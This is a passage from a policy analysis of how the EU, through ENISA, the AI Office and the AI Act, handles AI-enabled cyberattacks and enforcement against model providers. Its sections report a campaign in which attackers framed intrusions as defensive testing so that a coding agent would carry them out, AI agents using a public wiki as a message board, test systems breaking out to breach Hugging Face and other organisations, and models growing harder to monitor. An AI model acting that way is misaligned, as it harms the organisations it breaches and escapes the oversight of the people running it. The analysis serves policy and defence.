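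Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that the EU should learn from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose Automated Indicator Sharing service distributes traces in machine-readable form as they arrive. A similar service would save the Spanish CSIRT most of the time between 06:30 and 11:00. But automation does not remove the reasons for withholding traces. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that use of CISA's service had fallen sharply since 2020.

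### What AI providers can see

The timeline begins when a hospital notices locked records. If the gang rents a hosted model, the model's provider could have noticed signs of the attack four hours earlier. The provider's servers process the gang's instructions to the agent, the list of hospitals, the agent's code and the results it sends back. The provider also has the account's payment details and usual hours of activity. A CSIRT normally sees none of this and learns about an attack from victims, whose logs may show a rented server in another country but no sign of an AI model.

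Anthropic documented a case of this kind in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025. In mid-September of that year, the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group breached a small number of them.

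The operators had built a system that split each attack into small tasks, and they told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. The model searched the networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that it did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It also made mistakes that hindered the attackers, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

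Over about ten days Anthropic investigated the operation, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. The company did not name the authorities or say whether any were European. The public learned of the campaign about two months after its discovery.

The public report described the method but gave no server addresses, hashes or other traces. Several security researchers criticised the omission, because defenders could not search their logs for the same group. Anthropic had some reason to leave the traces out, since the group mostly used common open-source tools, whose hashes also turn up in ordinary security tests, and publication could have disturbed an investigation. It could still have given server addresses privately to every national CSIRT in the EU, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

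The outcome depended on one company's choices about whom to warn, when, and with how much detail. Another provider might have banned the accounts and told no one. The Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious incidents involving their models to the AI Office, but the earlier examples of misuse show that it is not always clear when a customer's attack counts as a serious incident. Reporting to the AI Office also does not by itself give a hospital the server addresses it needs to block.

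### What the Action Plan commits ENISA to do

The European Commission addresses this gap in one sentence of the Action Plan, under which ENISA "should explore ways to assist cooperation with AI providers" so that they share more threat intelligence. "Should" expresses an expectation, and ENISA would meet it even if it explored the options and concluded that cooperation was too difficult. The sentence has no deadline, is not among the nine key actions and places no demands on the providers.

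ENISA cannot compel an AI provider to share anything, so the Commission could hardly have promised more on ENISA's behalf. But it could have named a result, such as a contact point by the end of 2026. ENISA does not appear to have announced such an arrangement by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI would be a natural place to start, since ENISA now has working relations with both through its access to their models.

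A fairly modest arrangement could be useful. Each provider would name a contact who is available at night, and ENISA would give the providers a current list of such contacts at the national CSIRTs. When a provider had good evidence that an account was attacking an organisation in the EU, it would send the CSIRT in that organisation's country a report marked TLP:AMBER, with the target's name, the time, the attackers' server addresses and a short description of the method. ENISA would receive a copy without the target's name and look for the same pattern elsewhere. The list of contacts alone would be an improvement, since the warning about the Australian Medicare portal sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public.

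In the hospital example, suppose the provider spotted the account at 02:30, blocked it and warned the Spanish CSIRT. The agent would have attacked two hospitals by then. The gang could still open another account or switch providers. But the warning would give the CSIRTs the server's address and the name of the gateway, which they could use to protect the remaining hospitals whichever model the gang used next.

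Providers are seriously limited in what they can contribute. A legitimate security company testing a hospital's network sends a model much the same requests as a gang attacking it, so a provider that reported every suspicious conversation would overwhelm the CSIRTs with false alarms. Suppose a provider screens a million security-related sessions a month, of which 100 are real attacks, and its system catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. It would flag about 10,090 sessions, of which only 90, fewer than one in a hundred, would be attacks. The provider's staff therefore need to review flagged sessions before reporting any to a CSIRT.

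Privacy also limits sharing, because most users have done nothing wrong and routinely reporting their conversations to governments would be surveillance. A provider can reduce this problem by sharing facts about the attack, such as targets and servers, and releasing a customer's identity only when the police make a lawful request. A US provider may also have to consider what its own government wants to keep secret, particularly if American agencies are watching the same attackers.

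As open-weight models catch up with hosted ones, careful attackers will also have less reason to use a hosted service, where the provider monitors them. Threat intelligence from providers is therefore probably most useful now, and could be much less useful by the time a sharing arrangement is in place if negotiations take two years.

### ENISA's tasks, powers and resources

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 made ENISA a permanent agency and gives it tasks in developing policy, building national skills, supporting cooperation during incidents, preparing certification schemes, informing the public and advising on research. ENISA works with Europol's cybercrime centre and CERT-EU to prepare regular technical situation reports on incidents and threats. During a large incident, it combines national reports, passes information between technicians and politicians, and helps Member States handle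 the incident if they ask.

The Act gives ENISA none of the Commission's powers over AI providers, so it cannot inspect a company, demand documents or impose a fine. ENISA and the AI Office therefore hold different information.

| Situation | AI Office | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses a model in an attack | Receives the provider's report if the incident is serious, and can demand more information | Depends on what the provider or the AI Office chooses to share |
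| A model's safeguards are too weak | The Commission can require better ones | Can give technical advice |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in a product | Has no general role unless a model is involved | Receives the manufacturer's report and supports the CSIRTs |
| An attack spreads to several countries | Has no seat of its own in the networks, though the Commission takes part | Provides the networks' secretariat |

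The division makes sense because supervising a company and helping it fight an attacker are different jobs, and a provider may speak more freely to an agency that cannot fine it. The weak point is information sharing between the AI Office and ENISA. The AI Office could learn from a provider's report which method an attacker used, while ENISA has reports of unexplained break-ins that fit that method. The AI Act requires the AI Office to protect confidential information, and the Commission's Action Plan has no rule on when the AI Office should pass such a report to ENISA. The two could settle this in a short written agreement under which the AI Office removes business secrets and forwards the technical facts within a day.

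ENISA is small for the number of tasks it has. In recent years it has had a little over a hundred staff and an annual budget of roughly EUR 25 million, excluding money for specific tasks such as the Reserve. Since 2025 it has taken on the vulnerability database, the Single Reporting Platform and the Reserve, and the Action Plan adds the testing platform, the open-source campaign and new guidance.

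### ENISA's guidance on frontier AI

On 7 July, the same day as the Action Plan, ENISA published a note on frontier AI, its first contribution to the guidance that Key Action 4 requires. According to the note's version history, ENISA had an internal draft on 4 May, shared it with the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe four days later, and spent the following weeks on comments, editing and discussion with its Management Board. The note has the support of people who handle incidents, but it appeared three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and a warning about a particular attack would have to be issued much faster.

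ENISA describes an "authority gap". In many organisations, a committee has to approve every change to an important system but cannot meet in the few minutes an automated attack may leave. ENISA expects some operators will have to let software install patches without approval and accept that an update will occasionally break something. A hospital could decide in advance which systems may update themselves and which machines staff may disconnect at night without asking anyone.

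ENISA also wants defenders to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes. It cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that 75% of breached organisations had logs that should have revealed the intruder, but the signals were scattered across different tools. Palo Alto Networks sells products that combine such signals, but the finding still suggests that many hospitals could improve by using the data they already collect. This target is realistic only for organisations with staff or a contractor on duty all night, so small companies will need someone else to watch their systems.

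ENISA says national authorities should use AI to hunt for intruders, scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses and publish anonymised data from simulated AI attacks. They should also require operators to show each year that they can respond to an AI-accelerated incident. ENISA warns that several countries could face a surge of incidents just as more organisations have to report them. It asks how a CSIRT should choose among incidents that all meet the legal threshold but does not answer, recommending instead that governments define priorities and include private companies in their crisis plans.

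A more unusual proposal is to treat Europe's security data as a strategic asset. Incident reports, malware samples and network data from authorities and operators could train European defensive AI and, ENISA suggests, give the EU something to offer in negotiations with AI companies. The data would be valuable because developers have few good records of real attacks. But a hospital that shares details to help other hospitals may share less if they could end up in an American company's training data. ENISA attaches conditions, including anonymisation, access controls and a clear legal basis. It would also have to guard against poisoning, because an attacker could file false reports to train the system to ignore a real attack method.

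ENISA promised to refine and expand these recommendations in line with the Action Plan, but it does not appear to have published a fuller version by early December. CERT-EU's eight recommendations from April remain the most concrete EU advice on what to do first.

### The proposed new Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* explains that, under the proposal, ENISA would issue early alerts on cyber threats and support organisations hit by ransomware. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) adds that ENISA would take an active part in the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe, and build stores of threat intelligence with Europol and other authorities, making it a hub for the EU's shared picture of threats. ENISA would also get more money and staff and could charge fees,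 according to Europe.Table's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

These changes would expand ENISA's work for governments and victims. They would not make it a supervisor of AI providers, so it would still have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI for intelligence. But if ENISA could send alerts directly to thousands of hospitals, providers would have a better reason to contact it.

Member States support the general aim but have many questions. The Council of the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act 2 progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records requests for clarification on the early alerts, the ransomware helpdesk and ENISA's role in the CSIRTs Network. Twenty-three governments commented in writing on the general provisions and those on ENISA. Several questioned a plan for each Member State to send two national experts to the agency. The plan would add 54 people and increase ENISA's staff by about half,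 but they would come from national teams that are also short of specialists.

According to *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026), the European Parliament's industry committee is provisionally scheduled to vote on the proposal in January 2027, and the full Parliament in March. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. Until they do, ENISA keeps its 2019 mandate.

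### A stronger ENISA or stronger national teams

The main arguments for a stronger ENISA are speed and scale. An AI agent can attack hospitals in three countries in one night, and no national CSIRT sees the whole campaign. A provider that discovers the campaign will be more willing to report it once than 27 times. Small Member States also cannot afford specialists in every kind of attack. The auditors also found that the Commission and ENISA were duplicating work, because the Commission runs its own cyber situation centre with outside contractors while ENISA monitors the same threats.

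Member States reply that national security is their responsibility, and the EU's treaties say so explicitly. Their CSIRTs know the victims personally, speak their language and can send someone to an affected hospital. Much of the best intelligence comes from secret services, which will not give it to an agency whose reports go to 27 governments. Several Member States have asked the Council's lawyers whether the new Act has the right legal basis, since the Commission proposed it under the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The auditors also warned that the EU had not been vetting organisations that receive its cybersecurity funding, and that sensitive information could therefore reach foreign governments. That warning has probably made Member States less trusting.

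Much of this disagreement concerns information that ENISA does not need. The address of a server attacking hospitals is rarely a state secret, but how an intelligence service learned it may be, so a national authority can send the address without the source. ENISA could therefore collect and distribute technical traces, issue alerts and act as the contact for AI providers, while Member States decide who was behind an attack, how to respond and what remains classified. An alert could still do damage if it revealed a flaw before there was a patch, so the CSIRT that first reported the flaw should have a short time, perhaps two hours, to object to the alert.

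Resources are a more practical obstacle than sovereignty. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, supports the reform but says new tasks must come with adequate resources, specialist staff and a compulsory workforce plan, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*. If the extra staff came mainly from national CSIRTs, the EU would have a better view of the next attack on hospitals but fewer people to help them respond. The EU could avoid this by first giving ENISA the jobs only a central body can do, such as running a single night-time contact for AI providers and a single automatic feed of traces. Neither needs 54 people, and ENISA could probably start both under its existing mandate.

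## Enforcing the rules, and the dispute over whether they suffice

ENISA can only ask AI companies for help, but the European Commission can compel them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test the model, restrict its sale and fine its provider. By 6 December it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information.

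### The Commission's powers in order of use

The law sets few deadlines for the Commission, so most of the delays in the table are estimates.

| Article | Power | Trigger | Provider's rights | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Expert alert | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or systemic risk in a model | None at this stage | Weeks, for the panel to agree |
| 91 | Request for information | The Commission needs facts to check compliance | Can ask for more time, with reasons | Two months or more, including assessment of the reply |
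| 92 | Evaluation, with access to the model | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Written reasons and a deadline; can object to the chosen experts | Months |
| 93 | Order to comply, reduce risk, restrict, withdraw or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; an order to reduce risk also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | Normally at least ten working days to respond; can offer commitments | Weeks after the evaluation |
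| 101 | Fine | An intentional or negligent breach, or failure to comply with a request under Articles 91 to 93 | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to respond, access to the file, review by the Court of Justice | Months, and years if the provider goes to court |

The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the scientific panel, which can send it qualified alerts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so 31 of the 60 would have to agree. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to name a contact at the provider and explain the facts and reasons for it. The Commission can ignore an alert, and it can use its other powers without one.

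**Requests for information.** The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with providers since 2025. The European Commission says it may use formal powers if these talks are not enough. According to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), a formal request can cover the documents providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to assess compliance. Misleading or incomplete answers can lead to a fine.

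**Evaluation and access.** Article 92 gives the European Commission the right to access models through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Some press reports, including one by The Next Web, place this right in Article 55, which contains the provider's own duties, such as testing its model.

The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission demand a model's weights, the servers that host it and every kind of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see which tests the evaluators run. Offering only the public chat service, with all its filters on, would probably not satisfy such a demand.

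The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, so the Office would have to consult it between meetings if an evaluation were urgent.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The rule makes sense, but many of the most experienced testers earn their living from such contracts.

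The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation and the appointment of an EU representative. That list omits Article 55, which requires providers to secure systemic-risk models. If a provider neglects that security, the Commission therefore has to evaluate the model before it can order better safeguards, though it could fine the provider without an evaluation.

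The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model (stop further supply) or recall it (take back copies already supplied). The article doesn't require an evaluation for these stronger measures, although without one the Commission would struggle to show that a withdrawal was proportionate. The provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

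The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), extends the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to these providers. The ten-working-day period in the table comes from that regulation, and an authority can skip it in an emergency.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

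| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 20 billion | EUR 600 million | EUR 600 million |
| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million |
| EUR 200 million | EUR 6 million | EUR 15 million |

The fixed amount applies to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. For the smallest company in the table, the ceiling is 7.5% of turnover, so the maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for a start-up than for a very large company. The ceiling is based on the preceding year's turnover, which lowers it for a fast-growing company. If turnover rose from EUR 5 billion in 2026 to EUR 20 billion in 2027, a fine imposed in 2027 could not exceed EUR 150 million.

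The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also consider any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

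Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. This later deadline covers older open-weight models, such as the first version of DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, but not the Claude Mythos and GPT-6 models, which came out in 2026.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

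Henna Virkkunen described those questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies. The Commission has not said how many companies received the security questions.

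The Commission did not send security questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. As of September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The first round of questions may therefore have left out the companies with the most serious known incidents.

On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. Four days later he told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

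By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests concerned a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems and break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

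According to a report summarised in Uuk's newsletter in November, the Commission had asked for further details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, compulsory evaluation, order or fine concerning a cyber-capable model. ENISA had tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but both companies gave access voluntarily.

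Any case over the summer's incidents will face a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and the models were being tested. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is stronger for a model that the company later sold or planned to sell than for a purely internal one, because under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins with its main training run.

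The slow pace of enforcement is a problem even if the Commission wins. The Commission was still assessing the replies to the October requests at least eight weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in that time.

### The AI Office's capacity

The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, far fewer than the 100 that the chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter had supported for the safety unit alone. The team has to read Model Reports and incident reports, assess replies and prepare any formal case. It would also need to follow every provider's new releases.

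The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the Commission can hire members of the scientific panel as evaluators without an open call. According to Mätzler, the office also has a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be particularly valuable because an employee may know about a containment failure that appears in no report, but someone has to investigate each tip.

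Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post", and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai).

### National enforcement of NIS2

Even strict supervision of AI providers would not get the Spanish hospital's infusion-pump gateway patched. The national authority that enforces NIS2 is responsible for making the hospital do that.

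In one respect, that authority has stronger powers than the Commission does over AI models. It can inspect a hospital's premises and carry out random checks, whereas Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention unannounced visits to AI companies. For the most important organisations, which NIS2 calls "essential", the maximum fine under national law must be at least EUR 10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the others, it must be at least EUR 7 million or 1.4%, again whichever is higher.

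These powers exist only in countries that have written the directive into national law. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission sent formal warnings called reasoned opinions to 19 of the 27 Member States, including France, Germany and Spain. If a country still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties. In the July 2026 Action Plan, the Commission did not name the countries that were still late.

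The warnings put pressure on governments, not hospitals. A hospital in a country that missed the deadline may have had two more years before anyone could penalise it for poor patching than a hospital in a country that met it, although criminals can attack both at the same time. Late laws also weaken supervision in other countries, because an intruder can move from a poorly protected supplier in one country to its customers in another.

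The AI Act also relies on national authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems. Yicai, citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that only eight Member States had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

The European Commission also wants national supervisors to consider the risks from advanced AI when they enforce NIS2. For example, an authority needs no expertise in AI models to ask a hospital how soon it can patch a critical flaw on a weekend and whether anyone monitors its network at night.

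### Whether the EU needs new legislation

The European Commission's case against new laws assumes that existing laws cover models, products and the organisations that use them, that the powers under those laws are strong enough, and that the authorities will use those powers. The Commission calls the framework solid and robust to new technology "if implemented effectively". That condition concerns the third assumption, which is the easiest to dispute because national laws implementing NIS2 have been late and the AI Office is small.

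The existing rules cover most of the problem, apart from gaps such as models that a developer uses only internally, but they may not suit it well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, points out that legislators designed the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules before AI changed the speed and scale of vulnerability discovery. It warns that companies may struggle to investigate, confirm and report so many vulnerabilities within the deadlines, and that ENISA may struggle to process the reports.

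Critics of the Commission want different things. The 30 members of the European Parliament who wrote to Virkkunen in May criticised the rules themselves, while an open letter in November, which Uuk summarises, mainly asked for full use of existing law. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy and safety, wrote the November letter with two members of the Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

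Le Monde Informatique's *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité* criticises the Action Plan as a statement of intent that cannot constrain the models, most of which are American. That is true of the plan but not of EU law as a whole, because the AI Act applies to American providers that sell in the EU. Two cases show more clearly where the law is too weak and where the problem is how it is used.

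### A provider that refuses access

Critics are right that the EU has no binding right of access to AI models for defenders. Nothing in the AI Act entitles defenders to use a model, and the planned Access Blueprint will be voluntary. If a US company sold a model in the EU that was exceptionally good at breaking into networks, and ENISA asked to use it to search European software for flaws, the company could refuse without breaking the law.

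A new law could make such access a condition of selling in the EU. The Record notes that the EU, which has no frontier AI laboratory, will rely on regulation and a market of about 450 million customers to pursue its interests. The condition would work if the company valued European sales more than control over its model. Otherwise the company could leave, and hospitals that already used the model would lose it. A European law also could not override a US order barring foreigners from using the model.

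Suppose the company also refuses to let the AI Office test the model. The Office already has a binding right of access, so the question is how long it takes to enforce. In the example below, the law sets only one of the periods, the minimum of three weeks for the company to respond to the preliminary findings. The others are assumptions.

| Step | Weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The company answers a request for information, and the AI Office finds the answer insufficient | 10 | 10 |
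| The AI Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission demands access | 3 | 13 |
| The deadline for access passes | 2 | 15 |
| The Commission opens proceedings and writes its preliminary findings | 6 | 21 |
| The company responds | 3 | 24 |
| The Commission imposes a fine | 6 | 30 |

After thirty weeks, or about seven months, attackers could by Epoch AI's estimate download a model about as good as the one the company had never let the AI Office test. The company would owe at most EUR 600 million and could still refuse access. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could keep pressure on the company, but it sets no rate for them and explicitly grants only the power to impose fines.

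The Commission can act faster under the implementing regulation, which lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require an apparent breach of the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The refusal itself would count as the apparent breach. The risk is harder to show for a model that the AI Office has not tested, but the Commission could rely on published results, such as a successful attack on the Zero Energy range.

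This power may not survive a challenge in court. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, but Articles 92 and 101 of the AI Act authorise that regulation only to set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. A provider could argue that a measure this strong needed a vote by the Parliament and the Council. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner. A short amendment to the AI Act could settle the matter by adding interim measures and a daily penalty for refusing access. That would speed up enforcement more than a new law on AI and cybersecurity, which would take years to negotiate.

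The company might say that its model has already been tested enough. British evaluators, the US government and outside testers working under the Code may already have examined it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that if European access and evaluation procedures differ greatly from those of partner countries, companies will have to follow several inconsistent processes, and defenders will get important tools later.

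Duplicate testing burdens providers, particularly smaller ones with few engineers to support the tests. The AI Act limits this burden by letting the AI Office test a model to check compliance only if the information it has is insufficient. A provider that hands over a thorough independent report may therefore avoid another test. Some repetition is also useful, because a foreign institute may have tested an earlier version of the model or left out the safeguards that European users depend on.

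There is little evidence so far that enforcement deprives Europeans of access to advanced models. The US government caused the best-known interruption, in June, before the Commission's powers applied. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra in September, a month after those powers took effect. But four months is too short to rule out a loss of access, and no provider has yet faced an order or a fine. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies that build on these models to treat "availability in the EU" as a separate project risk and to design their software so that they can switch models by changing settings rather than rebuilding it.

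### A downloadable model that proves dangerous

Suppose instead that a developer outside the EU publishes a model's weights online. The developer has no office, staff or customers in Europe. Two weeks later, researchers find that the model can take over a typical hospital network without help.

The Joint Research Centre could easily test the model by downloading it and running it on its own computers, as it already does with Chinese models, so nobody would have to grant access. The scientific panel could send an alert, and the Commission could request a recall within weeks. The Commission could also fine the developer up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. But the developer could ignore both the request and the fine, and the Commission would have no obvious way to collect the money.

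The Commission might then turn to the site that hosts the weights, but Article 93 covers only the provider, which here is the developer. The EU's Digital Services Act might offer another route because it obliges hosting services to deal with notices of illegal content, but it is unclear whether the weights would count as illegal. Even a cooperative site could stop only new downloads. No order could reverse earlier ones, and anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

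Licence terms are not a substitute for recalling a model. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models even though Meta's licence expressly prohibited this.

The critics are therefore right that the EU lacks reach over foreign open-weight models, but new legislation would only partly solve this. A law could require an independent evaluation before anyone publishes the weights of a model above a certain level of hacking ability. Now the provider alone decides whether to publish, and the Code of Practice relies on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Since the provider cannot correct a misjudgement once the weights are published, the case for an outside check before release is strong.

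Such a law would bind Mistral in Paris and any foreign company with a substantial business in Europe, because they have sales to lose. It would also delay some open models that European hospitals could use for defence. The developer in this example would ignore the new law as it ignored the old one. The AI Office can do most against that developer by testing the model as soon as it appears and telling the national CSIRTs which attacks to expect.
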